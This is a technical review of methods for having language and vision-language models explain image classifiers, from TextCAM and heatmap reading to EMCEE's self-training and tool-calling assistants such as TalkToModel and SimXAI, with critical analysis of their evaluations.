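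$$\tfrac12\lVert T_c-E\omega\rVert^2+\lambda_1\lVert\omega\rVert_1+\lambda_2\,\omega^{\top}G\,\omega$$

The first term measures how badly the chosen words reproduce the vector. The second keeps the number of words small. The third, in which G contains the similarities between different words, discourages near-synonyms. TextCAM can also divide the channels into one group per word and draw a heatmap for each group. For a photograph of an egret, the maps for "gangly", "feathered" and "long-necked" each highlighted a different part of the bird.

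The clearest test used CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated scenes with simple solids. Zhao and colleagues trained one classifier for shape and another for colour on top of the same network. For a red ball, the two classifiers' heatmaps were almost identical, but TextCAM chose "ball" for the shape classifier and "red" for the colour classifier. It picked the correct word in all 100 test images for each classifier, even with yellow cylinders in the scene as distractions. No reader could have learned from the heatmap alone which property the classifier was using. But TextCAM was choosing from only six words, and the paper's evidence for ordinary photographs with a broad vocabulary is mainly selected examples.

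Another experiment used a shape classifier that had learned to rely on colour, because in its training data 90% of cubes were blue, 90% of balls were red and 90% of cylinders were yellow. Switching off 175 of its 2,048 channels raised its accuracy on colour-balanced images from 75.7% to 84.3%. TextCAM's words shifted from colours to shapes, while the Grad-CAM maps highlighted the same areas as before. Zhao and colleagues found the 175 channels with a separate colour detector, although they present this as debiasing guided by TextCAM. The result therefore shows that TextCAM's words change when the classifier uses different features, but not that TextCAM can find the fault by itself. In a third test, TextCAM gave mostly shape words for classifiers trained on sketches and relatively more colour words for those trained on clip art, as expected.

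TextCAM's words describe what CLIP finds in common among the images that activate a channel, which can include things that merely appear alongside the cause of the activation. If most striped images in the training data show zebras on grass, "grassland" may fit almost as well as "striped". The method also needs access to the classifier's internals and a large set of images, so an assistant with only a heatmap cannot use it. Zhao and colleagues also got coherent words with a Swin Transformer, but they warn that the channel weights are less stable for some transformers.

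### Vision-language models as readers

A much simpler method is to show the heatmap to a vision-language model and ask for a description. *LangXAI* (2024), an early system of this kind, reported an average BERTScore of 0.9. BERTScore measures how closely a generated text resembles a reference text. A high score is weak evidence that the model read the heatmap correctly, since two descriptions that differ only in "left ear" and "right ear" are very similar as texts.

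Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Framework for Automated Explain Vision Model Using Vision-Language Models*, tested the vision-language model's reading of the heatmap more directly. They suspected that the overlay hid features the model needed, so they also tried blacking out the unimportant parts of the photograph and leaving the rest uncoloured. They then judged about 200 outputs themselves, rejecting any that contained wrong information, did not match the predicted object or gave a score inconsistent with its reasoning.

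| Model | Acceptable with overlay | Acceptable with blacked-out image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 75.6% | 85.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 54.2% | 79.4% |

The blacked-out image has a cost of its own. Nguyen and colleagues multiply each pixel by

$$M=\frac{1}{1+e^{\alpha(\beta-v)}}$$

where v is its score between 0 and 1. With their settings of α = 25 and β = 0.4, a pixel with a score of 0.3 keeps 8% of its brightness and one with a score of 0.5 keeps 92%. Scores of 0.5 and 1 therefore look almost the same, and the assistant can no longer say which of the visible parts mattered most.

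In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol to describe seven explanation pictures, one of them a heatmap over a photograph of a circuit board. The prompt specified a fixed series of points to cover, such as how to read the colours and what the highlighted region means in this case, and gave background on the classifier and its task. The text located the yellow area around a connector on the left of the board and included a caution that the map showed where the anomaly was, but not its cause or type. The description is sensible, but the study measured how people reacted to the texts, not whether the texts were correct.

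Accuracy figures for the models of 2026 seem to exist only for charts. In *Disentangling Visual and Factual Correctness in LVLMs' Visualization Literacy*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models a standard 53-question chart test on which people average 65.5%. They then built charts that contradict well-known facts, for example by making Mars larger than Jupiter. As a control, they removed the names from these charts so that the models could not answer from known facts.

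| Model | Standard test | Altered chart, names removed | Altered chart: answer from the chart | Altered chart: answer from known facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 94.3% | 90.8% | 6.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 94.9% | 91.7% | 79.4% | 13.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.1% | 75.3% | 49.0% | 38.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.9% | 35.8% | 17.5% | 57.8% |

GPT-5.5 could read three quarters of the charts without names, but followed only half of them when names were included. All 30 people who took the same test mostly followed the chart. Telling the models to trust the chart made Claude Opus 4.7 follow it more often but had no detectable effect on GPT-5.5. Lee and colleagues ran the models at their lowest reasoning setting, so the results probably understate what the models can do. GPT-5.5's score on the standard test rose to 93.9% when the prompt told it to describe the chart and extract the values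 before answering.

These results may not carry over to heatmaps. Dong and Crisan (2025), in *Probing the Visualization Literacy of Vision Language Models*, note that charts, unlike ordinary photographs, require a precise translation of visual marks into quantities. Reading a heatmap overlay requires this translation and also the recognition of a partly hidden object, usually without labels. *LLMs have Visualization Literacy* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, also uses charts. Dahou, Huynh and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Can't See the Obvious*, tested a skill closer to spotting a highlighted patch. They asked models to find the item that stood out by colour, brightness or orientation. GPT-4o, also an old model, scored 47.6%.

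### The swapped-heatmap test

An assistant may report that a classifier relied on a cat's ears and whiskers when the heatmap is red over a cushion in the corner. It has then described the object in the photograph instead of the highlighted area. Vision-language models are prone to this error because the photograph and the label already suggest a plausible answer, much as the name "Jupiter" does in the altered chart. The error is hard to notice in ordinary use because a good classifier's heatmaps usually do cover the object, so an assistant can be right without reading them. The conversations collected in Singapore would rarely have exposed it either, because their explanations were hand-picked.

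A simple test is to change only the heatmap and keep the photograph, the label and the question the same. The tester can move the red area to another part of the picture, use the map from a different photograph or scatter the scores at random. The assistant should then name the newly highlighted part or, for the random map, say that no region stands out. The tester has to check the answer against the known position of the red area, because an answer can change and still be wrong. The tester also has to repeat each question several times because the models' answers vary.

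Two controls make the result easier to interpret. One removes the heatmap, and the other shows it on a plain grey background and asks only where the red area is. For example, an assistant might name the right part for 90% of the original maps but only 30% of the moved ones. If it still guesses the originally highlighted part 85% of the time without any map, reading the map contributes very little to the 90%. If it finds the red area on the grey background 95% of the time, it can read the map but relies on the photograph instead when both are present. Lee and colleagues divide the corresponding rates for charts, and the same calculation here gives 30/95, or about 0.32. If the assistant also fails on the grey background, it can't read the picture at all, and a list of regions would work better.

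*See or Recall* (2025) applied similar controls to charts. On one bar-chart question, a model answered correctly 60% of the time with the chart and its real-world context, 23.3% with the chart alone, 20% with the context alone, and 13.3% with neither. Testing the model only with both would not have shown how much it depended on the context.

The swap test changes the heatmap and checks whether the assistant's description changes with it. It resembles the sanity checks for explanation methods, which randomise the classifier and check whether the map changes. An assistant can therefore pass the swap test by accurately describing a map that has little to do with the classifier.

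### From words to user

Even an accurate description can mislead the user. The percentage of weight on a region describes how the scores are spread over the picture, not what the classifier would do with a different picture. Someone who hears that half the weight lies on the face may mistakenly infer that hiding the face would halve the probability of "Siamese cat". The assistant could add that only a new run with the face covered would show the effect.

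Asking users whether they understand will not reveal such mistakes. The 128 participants in the experiment by Truss and colleagues rated their agreement with "I understand how the model works" on a five-point scale, with and without the generated texts. The texts raised the average rating by 0.35 points. The largest increase, 0.53 points, was for the circuit board, where the text explained only which part of the board had influenced the classifier.

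## Training a vision-language model to hold the conversation

The 60 expert conversations from Singapore were too few to train an assistant on, and the research group knew of no other collection. In their later study, Zhang and colleagues therefore had LLaVA-1.5, a vision-language model from 2023, generate its own training data. They call the system EMCEE, short for "fEw-shot Multi-round ConvErsational Explanation". In each round, the model generates conversations about explanation pictures, a second program removes answers that look false, and the researchers train the model on the rest. The retrained model generates the conversations for the next round. Five rounds produced the finished assistant, which Zhang and colleagues describe as the first that can answer free-form questions about a static explanation.

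### The prompt

EMCEE uses one prompt format for generating conversations, for training and for talking to users. The prompt opens with a description of a chat between a curious, well-educated person and a helpful assistant, and an instruction to vary the questions. It then gives the classifier's task and name, the photograph, the predicted class, the explanation picture and a short description of the explanation method. Example conversations may follow, and the prompt ends with a marker that opens the user's turn.

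Because a language model continues the text it receives, LLaVA-1.5 follows that last marker with a question that a user might ask, then the assistant's answer, then another question, until it has written a whole conversation. In the finished system, a real user asks the questions and the model writes only the answers. The prompt contained either no example conversation or one during generation and training, and up to three in tests.

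LLaVA-1.5 bases its invented answers partly on the descriptions of the explanation methods, so errors in the descriptions can carry over into the answers. Zhang and colleagues' sample prompts contain a few such errors. The description of Grad-CAM is the textbook account for convolutional networks, but the classifier is the Swin Transformer. In the description of SHAP, red pixels raise the probability of "truck", but the predicted class is "leopard". The description of Integrated Gradients equates dark pixels with importance and does not mention that scores can be negative. If the training prompts contained the same sentences, the model could have learned from them in hundreds of examples per round.

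### The repetition penalty

In each round, LLaVA-1.5 wrote 2,000 conversations, 500 for each of Grad-CAM, LIME, Integrated Gradients and SHAP. Language models tend to produce common phrases too often and rare ones too rarely, so training a model on its own output can narrow the range of questions and answers from round to round. Zhang and colleagues tried to prevent this with a repetition penalty, which makes the model less likely to choose words that have already occurred.

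A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It computes a raw score, or logit, z for every token in its vocabulary, divides the logits by a number called the temperature, T, and converts the results into probabilities with a softmax. A higher temperature brings the probabilities closer together. EMCEE adds a penalty θ to the temperature of every token in G, the set of words that have occurred in the current round's conversations:

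$$p_i=\frac{\exp\big(z_i/(T+\theta\cdot\mathbb{1}[i\in G])\big)}{\sum_j\exp\big(z_j/(T+\theta\cdot\mathbb{1}[j\in G])\big)}$$

The indicator 𝟙 is 1 for tokens in G and 0 for all others. With EMCEE's settings of T = 1.2 and θ = 1.1, the model divides the logit of a seen token by 2.3 and that of an unseen token by 1.2.

Suppose only two tokens are possible, a seen one with a logit of 4 and an unseen one with a logit of 3. Without the penalty, the scores after division are 3.33 and 2.5, which gives the seen token a probability of 70%. With the penalty, the seen token's score falls to 4/2.3 = 1.74 while the unseen token's stays at 2.5, so the seen token's probability drops to 32%.

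When logits are negative, the penalty encourages repetition, because dividing a negative number by 2.3 raises it towards zero. Subtracting 7 from both logits in the example gives −3 for the seen token and −4 for the unseen one. Without the penalty, the seen token still has a probability of 73%, because the softmax depends only on the difference between the logits. The penalty raises the seen token's logit to −1.30 and leaves the unseen token's at −4, which increases the seen token's probability to 94%.

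The penalty comes from *CTRL* (2019), where θ multiplies the temperature instead of being added to it, but the formula there has the same error of dividing negative logits. Hollows (2026) writes in *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties* that a user reported the problem in 2019 to Hugging Face, which maintains a widely used language-model library. The library now divides positive logits and multiplies negative ones. Hollows shows that even the corrected version depends on where a model's logits lie relative to zero, which training leaves arbitrary. In five models he examined, the share of seen tokens with positive logits ranged from 17% to 95%. How often EMCEE's formula works backwards therefore depends on LLaVA-1.5's logits, which Zhang and colleagues do not report.

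The software may not have computed exactly the printed formula. A θ of 1.1 is a normal setting when θ multiplies the temperature, and in the first example it would lower the seen token's probability only from 70% to 63%. The same value is a very strong penalty when it is added to the temperature. However, the formula in *User-Centered Dialogue Systems* (Zhang, 2024), the doctoral thesis that includes EMCEE, also adds θ to the temperature.

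The penalty also changes during a round, because G grows with every conversation and soon contains most ordinary words. Two competing seen tokens both have a temperature of 2.3, so one with a logit of 4 beats one with a logit of 3 with a probability of 61%. For common words, the penalty therefore becomes a general increase in randomness. It also can't distinguish a stale question from a necessary term, such as "heatmap" or "gradient", which an accurate account of Grad-CAM needs every time. Hollows measured the effect of penalising necessary repetition in JSON, a data format that requires many brackets and quotation marks. With the corrected penalty at θ = 1.3, the share of valid output fell from 97% to 23%.

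### The detector of false statements

Making a conversation more varied does not ensure that it is correct. LLaVA-1.5 generated one answer saying that Grad-CAM had no limitations and another saying that LIME produces classifications. Zhang and colleagues built a detector to find such answers and removed each one together with its question.

To train the detector, the researchers collected 1,500 sentences, half of them true and half false. Machine-learning students took 250 true sentences from their class notes and wrote 250 false ones based on them. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, wrote 500 true sentences about explanation methods and then altered them to produce 500 false ones, and experts checked the results. For example, one true sentence was that LIME works with any model it can probe with altered inputs, and the false version was that LIME works only with models designed for it.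 They used 80% of the sentences to train BERT, a small language model often used for sorting texts, and kept the rest for validation and testing. BERT judged 79.5% of the test sentences correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

If 300 of 1,000 generated answers are false and the detector is right 79.5% of the time for both true and false answers, it keeps about 62 false answers and 556 true ones, so 10% of the remaining training answers are still false. It also discards about 144 true answers. If half of the generated answers were false, about 20% of those kept would be false. The 30% assumption is realistic for LLaVA-1.5, since human annotators later judged about 28% of its answers to users incorrect. It is harder to check whether the detector is equally accurate for true and false answers, because Zhang and colleagues give only the overall accuracy.

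The detector may do worse on conversations than on its test sentences. It was trained on single sentences but has to classify whole answers, which may mix true and false statements. It also receives only the answer, not the question or the picture. It can safely reject "No, there are no limitations to the method" for any explanation method, but "Yes, it can" may be true or false depending on the question. Removing a turn can also leave a gap in the conversation, for instance when the next question refers to the deleted answer.

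The detector may also have learned to spot restrictive wording instead of falsehood. Of the six false sentences that Zhang and colleagues print as examples, three contain the word "only", while none of the six true ones does. Adding a restriction is an easy way to make a true statement false, so a program trained on many such pairs could score well from the wording alone. Twelve sentences are too few to show that this happened. A test on false statements written independently, not by altering true ones, would better measure how well the detector tells true statements from false ones.

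### Fine-tuning over five rounds

Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing model on a smaller, specialised set of examples. LLaVA-1.5 consists of an image encoder, which turns a picture into vectors, a projector, which converts these vectors into a form that a language model can use, and the language model itself. Zhang and colleagues trained only the language model. They used LoRA, a technique that leaves each original table of weights W unchanged and learns a correction to it, made from two thin tables B and A:

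$$W'=W+BA$$

If W is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. EMCEE uses a rank of 128, so B has 128 columns and A has 128 rows, and together they contain only about 1 million. Each round of training went through the filtered conversations three times. The next round started with a new set of 2,000.

Because the encoder and the projector stayed fixed, the training could change how the language model interpreted their output, but it could not recover heatmap details that the encoder had missed. It also provided no correct readings to learn from. If LLaVA-1.5 described a red patch on the cushion as being on the cat's face, and the detector found no false general statement in the answer, the misreading became a training example.

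### Overlap with the experts' answers

Zhang and colleagues used the 60 expert conversations as a reference for an automatic test. They set aside 42 for testing, 10 for validation and 8 as examples for the prompts, then measured how closely the wording of the generated replies matched that of the experts.

BLEU is based on the share of word sequences in the generated reply that also occur in the expert's reply. ROUGE, in its usual form, measures the share of the expert's sequences that the generated reply contains. The number after each name refers to the length of the sequences, and ROUGE-L looks for the longest series of words that both replies have in the same order. With two example conversations in the prompt, the scores were as follows:

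| Measure | LLaVA-1.5 | EMCEE | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.2160 | 0.3056 | 41% |
| BLEU-2 | 0.1329 | 0.2336 | 76% |
| BLEU-3 | 0.0985 | 0.1945 | 97% |
| BLEU-4 | 0.0813 | 0.1721 | 112% |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.3365 | 0.4629 | 38% |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.1469 | 0.2964 | 102% |
| ROUGE-3 | 0.1014 | 0.2454 | 142% |
| ROUGE-L | 0.2883 | 0.4054 | 41% |

Zhang and colleagues report improvements of 81.6% in BLEU and 80.5% in ROUGE, each the average of four relative gains. The longer sequences push these averages up, because LLaVA-1.5 scored so low on them that a modest absolute gain doubles the score. Averaging the scores first and then comparing the two models gives gains of 71% and 62%. The reported results use two examples, the number at which both models scored highest. The average relative gains were larger with none, one or three, so this choice did not exaggerate EMCEE's advantage.

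Example conversations alone also raised the scores. Without any training, LLaVA-1.5's BLEU-4 score rose eightfold, from 0.0103 with no examples to 0.0813 with two. The model probably picked up the length and phrasing of the experts' replies, since two conversations about other pictures can hardly have taught it that much about explanation methods. EMCEE could pick up the same style in training, because some of its generation prompts contained an expert conversation.

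Like BERTScore, word overlap is a poor measure of whether an explanation is right. Suppose an expert wrote, "Red marks the regions that mattered most." The reply "Blue marks the regions that mattered most" shares six of its seven words with the expert's sentence but is wrong. "The redder the colour, the more that area counted" is right, but only two of its nine words count as matches. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that high overlap does not guarantee that a reply is understandable or fits the conversation.

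*OpenVAM* (2026), a study of models that explain which parts of a scene attract attention, supplements these measures with GPT-4.1 scores for a similar reason. GPT-4.1 compares each generated explanation with a reference and scores it from 0 to 1, tolerating differences in wording but marking down invented objects. This method would be more likely to detect that red had become blue, but it would still need a correct reference text for every picture.

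The overlap test also leaves out half of the training material. The expert conversations cover only Grad-CAM and LIME, so the scores do not measure how well EMCEE explains Integrated Gradients or SHAP.

### What each component contributed

To find out which parts of the procedure mattered, Zhang and colleagues removed them one at a time. The last two columns of this table give the average relative drop across the four BLEU scores and the four ROUGE scores:

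| Version | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | BLEU drop | ROUGE drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full EMCEE | 0.1721 | 0.4054 | | |
| Without the repetition penalty | 0.1657 | 0.3798 | 5.3% | 6.6% |
| One round only | 0.1465 | 0.3756 | 11.8% | 10.1% |
| Without the detector | 0.1408 | 0.3625 | 15.1% | 15.3% |

Removing the detector lowered the scores most. Zhang and colleagues report drops of 10.7% in BLEU and 15.3% in ROUGE, but the BLEU figure covers only BLEU-1, while the ROUGE figure averages all four ROUGE scores. The two drops are almost equal when calculated the same way.

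The model keeps most of its improvement over LLaVA-1.5 after each of these removals. A single round of training achieves about 72% of the full gain in BLEU-4, and five rounds without the detector achieve about 66%. This fits the suspicion that the overlap scores largely reflect the style of the replies, which a model can also learn from unfiltered conversations. The repetition penalty's small effect is hard to interpret because Zhang and colleagues report one figure per version, without a margin of error.

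The penalty seems to matter more when training continues for longer. Without it, the scores rose at first and then fell sharply after the third round. Without the detector, they fell sharply after the fifth. With both, BLEU-4 declined slightly after the fifth round and ROUGE-L levelled off around the sixth and seventh. Zhang and colleagues chose five rounds based on the validation conversations. They conclude that the two components slow the deterioration caused by training on self-generated text. The evidence that the penalty does this by increasing variety is indirect, because they measured overlap with the experts' replies rather than the variety of the synthetic conversations.

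### Ratings of correctness and clarity

Zhang and colleagues tested the answers more directly in a small human evaluation. They used conversations from their 60-person experiment, in which some participants talked to EMCEE and others to LLaVA-1.5, and randomly selected ten answers from each model for each of their three categories of questions. Three annotators marked whether each answer was factually correct and whether it was understandable.

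| Questions | Correct: LLaVA-1.5 | Correct: EMCEE | Understandable: LLaVA-1.5 | Understandable: EMCEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| About the given explanation | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Extended | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

EMCEE was correct more often in every category, by roughly one answer in ten. Its answers were clearly easier to understand only for questions about the explanation on the screen. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to generating both questions and answers from a prompt that contains the explanation. The annotators agreed reasonably well, with a Fleiss' kappa (0 at chance level, 1 for perfect agreement) of 0.675 for correctness and 0.57 for clarity.

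These ratings are better evidence than the overlap scores, but the sample is very small. With ten answers in each cell, a single answer can move a result by ten percentage points. Each model also answered a different set of questions, drawn from its own conversations, so one set may have been easier. Two of the averages are 0.78, which is impossible with 30 yes-or-no ratings, since the nearest possible values are 0.77 and 0.80.

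Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement in correctness to the detector. That is plausible, but the annotators did not rate a version of EMCEE trained without the detector, so the ratings do not show how much of the improvement came from it rather than the rest of the training.

About 17% of EMCEE's answers were still incorrect. Participants asked an average of nine questions per conversation, so at this rate they would receive one or two wrong answers in each. Someone who has just learned what Grad-CAM is has little chance of recognizing which answers are wrong.

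### What the training does not cover

Zhang and colleagues distinguish false output that contradicts general facts, such as the claim that Grad-CAM has no limitations, from false output that does not fit the instructions or the context, which here includes the picture. Their detector addresses only the first kind, and they leave the second to future work. "The classifier relied mainly on the cat's ears" contradicts no general fact, so it can pass the detector even if the heatmap highlights a cushion. The EMCEE results include no swapped-heatmap test or other check that isolates how well the model reads the picture.

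EMCEE also cannot run the classifier or an explanation method. It has only one photograph, one explanation picture and general knowledge to work from. If a user asks what would happen if the animal's face were hidden, it can only guess or describe how to find out. Training on synthetic conversations may make the problem worse, because LLaVA-1.5 could not compute results when it generated the answers, and any plausible-sounding invented result could become a training example.

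### Do current models still need this training?

Stronger general models could already supply much of what EMCEE learned. GPT-4 Turbo wrote two thirds of the sentences used for the detector, including 500 true ones about explanation methods. Experts checked its sentences, but it could evidently produce a good deal of accurate material on the subject in 2024 without special training. Some technical obstacles have also shrunk. *LZ Penalty* (2025) reports that recent frontier chat models largely no longer need a repetition penalty. However, that finding concerns loops within a single text, and anyone who wanted 2,000 different training conversations would still have to ensure variety.

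Later systems have mostly relied on general models, as Truss and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues did to describe explanation pictures. Their results can't be compared with EMCEE's ratings because the tasks and criteria differ.

*SimXAI* provides the most relevant measurement. Its assistant is a language model with 8 billion parameters, trained in tool calling (choosing a program to run, filling in its inputs and reporting the result) but not fine-tuned on conversations about explanations. The researchers used 71 test questions to measure response-to-tool faithfulness, which is whether the assistant's answers matched the explanation output it had received. EMCEE's detector did not check this property. The answers matched in 93.6% of cases for a system that judges the sentiment of texts and in 91.5% for one that predicts heart rates. However, the assistant received its information in a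 form it could read directly and did not have to interpret a heatmap.

A fair test would give a current vision-language model EMCEE's prompt, questions and pictures, and have annotators judge both models' answers without knowing which model wrote them. Nobody seems to have published such a test. Until someone does, the case for repeating EMCEE's training with a current model is weak, because the training mainly improved general knowledge and phrasing. Repeating it could still be useful for a small model that has to run on an organisation's own computers, provided the filter also compares each answer with the picture.

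Fine-tuning would not let an assistant answer questions that need a new computation. In Xuan and colleagues' system, a general language model interprets the question and selects an explanation method, and a program then runs that method on the AI system being explained. They decided against having the language model generate explanation values itself, and against training a separate model to recognise what users want.

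## Having a language model run explanation tools

A second kind of assistant has access to the classifier and to programs that explain it, so it doesn't have to guess what the classifier would do with a different picture. It turns the user's question into a computation, runs it and reports the result. It may still run the wrong computation or misreport the result.

### Intents, rules and templates

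The first assistants of this kind used a design that goes back to GUS, a dialogue program from 1977. One component recognises what the user wants, a second applies rules to keep track of the conversation and choose the next step, and a third inserts the result into a prewritten sentence.

Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022) applied this plan to classifiers that work on tables of data, such as patient records, in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*. Their system, TalkToModel, uses a language model to translate each question into a small programming language that resembles SQL, the standard database query language. "How important is BMI for patients over thirty?" becomes one operation that selects the patients over thirty and another that ranks BMI (body mass index) among the features. Other operations change a value, list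 the classifier's typical mistakes, or search for a counterfactual explanation, which is a change to the input that would change the decision. When a user asks which features mattered, TalkToModel runs several explanation methods and reports the most faithful explanation.

Language models sometimes write code that does not run. When TalkToModel translates a question into its own language, it prevents this by giving a probability of zero to every token that would break the language's rules. The translation is always valid but can still be wrong. Slack and colleagues had crowd workers reword questions about three datasets, and the best translator they tested got between 63.5% and 76.8% of them exactly right. For questions that needed a combination of operations absent from the training examples, its accuracy was between 24.1% and 51.2%.

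In *INTERROLANG*, Feldhus, Wang and colleagues adapted TalkToModel to text classifiers, such as a hate speech detector. Their best version uses one small model to pick the operation and another to find the details the operation needs, such as an example's number. It correctly interpreted 79% to 84% of the questions that participants typed in their user study.

*From Black Boxes to Conversations* (Nguyen, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2022) describes XAgent, a system that starts from the 73 questions in the question bank. The developers used GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to paraphrase the questions, and trained a small network to match whatever a user types to one of the originals. If the best match has a probability below 0.5, XAgent asks the user to rephrase. Otherwise it looks up the method for that question in a table, for example SHAP for "why" and a counterfactual method for "why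 not". Only 23 of the 73 questions need an explanation method. Most of the others need a stored fact, such as the size of the training set, or a simple run of the classifier. The network found the right question 72% of the time, and 85% in a separate test with only the 23 questions that need an explanation method.

Of these three systems, only XAgent handled images. In a sample conversation, a network classifies a small image of a handwritten digit as a 7. The user asks why, and XAgent marks the important parts in red with SHAP. The user then asks how the image would have to change to become a 9, and XAgent runs CFProto, a counterfactual method that redraws the digit. Nguyen and colleagues could not offer changes to a single chosen feature of an image, because image features are hard to define. Their method for "how to still be this" questions worked only on tables and text. They did not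 test the image conversation on users, and digits on a plain background are much simpler than photographs.

*XAgent* (Nguyen, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2024) presents a later web version, demonstrated on loan data, and leaves images to future work. This version uses the language model Llama-2 to smooth the wording of the prewritten sentences and define technical terms. Its developers deliberately prefer an inaccurate definition to none so that the conversation keeps flowing, but that is a poor choice for users who are new to the terms.

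### A question containing "it"

People rarely repeat everything in a follow-up question. TalkToModel's language therefore has operations that fetch the previous selection of data and the previous computation. InterroLang has a rule that "this" refers to the last example discussed. The first version of XAgent left out the component that tracks the conversation, because its developers assumed that each question contains all the information needed to answer it.

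*SimXAI* gives an example of TalkToModel's method failing. A user asks what the classifier would predict if a patient's glucose were 50, and learns that diabetes is still unlikely. The user then asks, "What if it was 105?" TalkToModel leaves glucose at 50, sets the patient's BMI to 105 and reports that diabetes is likely. The user meant glucose, and with glucose at 105 the classifier still predicts no diabetes. TalkToModel ran the computation correctly but on the wrong values. The user could notice the mistake because the prewritten sentence lists the glucose and BMI values.

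XAgent fails more harmlessly. When a user asks "Why?" after seeing a loan refusal, it says it is unsure what the question means and lists alternatives. Both examples come from SimXAI's developers, who deliberately looked at cases in which the older systems had failed, so they don't show how often such failures occur.

### One language model in place of three components

Newer assistants rely on tool calling, which needs only a general language model and descriptions of the available programs. *ECHO* (Vanbrabant, Eerlings and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the advantage with the Fibonacci numbers, where each number is the sum of the two before it. A language model may be able to explain this rule perfectly and still add the numbers incorrectly, but if it writes the rule as a program and runs it, the sums will be right. Similarly, an assistant that understands what it means to hide part of a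 picture can have the classifier compute the new probability.

ECHO explains models trained on tables, using a set of prepared tools and writing new ones when none fits. It shows the user a plan before carrying it out. *SimXAI* criticises a different part of ECHO's design, in which the language model can try again until the user is satisfied with the answer. Users can judge whether an answer is plausible, but not whether it is faithful to the classifier.

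SimXAI replaces the three components of the older plan with a single language model. For each question, the model works through these steps:

1. It decides whether the question needs a function. If not, it answers from its own knowledge.
2. It chooses a function from the list.
3. It takes the inputs for the function from the question and the conversation so far.
4. If an input is missing or invalid, it searches the conversation again, and if that fails, it asks the user.
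5. It runs the function and writes an answer based on the output.

In the diabetes example, the third step has to replace "it" with "glucose". With SimXAI in place of TalkToModel's own dialogue components, the assistant did this and answered correctly.

The list contains 11 functions, based on the types in the question bank. The right-hand column shows what a user might ask about the photograph of the Siamese cat if an assistant had such functions for images.

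| Function | Possible question |
|---|---|
| Get the prediction | What label did the cat get? |
| Explain the classifier's overall behaviour | What does it usually rely on? |
| Explain one prediction | Why "Siamese cat"? |
| Explain why not | Why not "Egyptian cat"? |
| Explain how to be that | What change would make it "Egyptian cat"? |
| Explain how to still be this | What could change without affecting the label? |
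| Explain what if | What if the background were hidden? |
| Get performance | How often is the classifier right? |
| Get information about the data | Which photographs did it learn from? |
| Get information about the model | What kind of network is it? |
| Get information about the output | What does 0.90 mean? |

None of the functions describes the explanation method itself. If a user asks whether red means warmth, or whether LIME is part of the classifier, the answer comes from the language model's own knowledge in step 1, with no function output to check it against. About half of the questions in the expert conversations from Singapore concerned explanations and explanation methods. A function that retrieves a checked description of each method would cover many of these questions.

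### What SimXAI's scores measure

*SimXAI* tests whether the language model can choose the right function, keep its answer true to the function's output, and use earlier parts of the conversation.

| Ability | Test material | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the function | 462 single questions | 86% |
| | 26 questions in 10 short conversations | 88% |
| | 40 questions in 4 long conversations about sentiment in texts | 92.5% |
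| | 31 questions in 4 long conversations about heart rate | 96% |
| Response-to-tool faithfulness | Sentiment | 93.6% |
| | Heart rate | 91.5% |
| Using context coherently | Sentiment | 90.9% |
| | Heart rate | 94.7% |

The scores for choosing a function rise with the length of the conversation, and SimXAI's developers suggest that context helps the language model understand what users want. However, the single questions came from two existing datasets, while GPT-5.1 wrote the long conversations, some of them from a prompt that contained SimXAI's 11 function descriptions. Questions written to fit a list of functions are probably easier to match to that list. Five colleagues of the developers gave the generated conversations an average realism rating of 3.75 out of 5.

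These scores depend only on the name of the function. An assistant that chose "what if" for the question about glucose but then changed BMI would still get full marks. For a question about a photograph, working out which region the user means is often harder than choosing the function.

Response-to-tool faithfulness covers the last step, from function output to answer. The testers wrote the correct output for each question themselves, gave it to the assistant, and marked whether each answer was faithful to it. The 71 questions cannot be divided between the two subjects in a way that produces both percentages. Each percentage would fit a set of 47 questions, with three errors in one and four in the other. The sets are small either way, so a few more errors would noticeably lower the scores.

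If the assistant's mistakes in choosing functions are independent of its mistakes in reporting outputs, about 87% of its answers would contain neither. SimXAI's developers stress that none of these scores measures whether the explanation method is faithful to the classifier.

They also checked whether a second language model could replace the human markers. It agreed with the human marks on faithfulness about 90% of the time. That would be useful for monitoring an assistant in daily use, but a judge that is wrong about one answer in ten can't reliably find errors that are rarer than that.

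### The 30-person comparison

*SimXAI* then tested whether better handling of questions helps people. Thirty laypeople recruited online each used the original TalkToModel and a version with SimXAI as its dialogue component, in random order. Both assistants had the same diabetes classifier, data and explanation programs. With each one, participants answered nine multiple-choice questions, such as which feature mattered most for a particular patient or what the classifier would predict if a value rose.

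| Result | TalkToModel | With SimXAI |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, leaving out "unable to answer" | 59.0% | 92.1% |
| Correct answers, counting "unable to answer" as wrong | 53.3% | 84.1% |
| Turns per correct answer | 2.70 | 1.32 |
| Turns per conversation | 12.4 | 10.0 |
| Minutes per conversation | 7.4 | 5.8 |
| Participants who preferred it | 17% | 80% |

The improvement in accuracy is large under both ways of handling the questions that participants gave up on (p < 0.001 for both). Participants also rated SimXAI much higher than TalkToModel for keeping track of the conversation (4.37 against 3.13 out of 5). They rated TalkToModel slightly higher for speed, but the difference was not significant.

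The study compared two assistants and had no group that used only a static explanation, so it can't show that conversation helps people more than a fixed picture or table would. A bad assistant may well be worse than none, and outperforming one would then prove little. The data were also rows of numbers, with a name and a value for every feature. Participants could ask about glucose by name, without having to point to an image region or wonder whether the assistant had found the right one.

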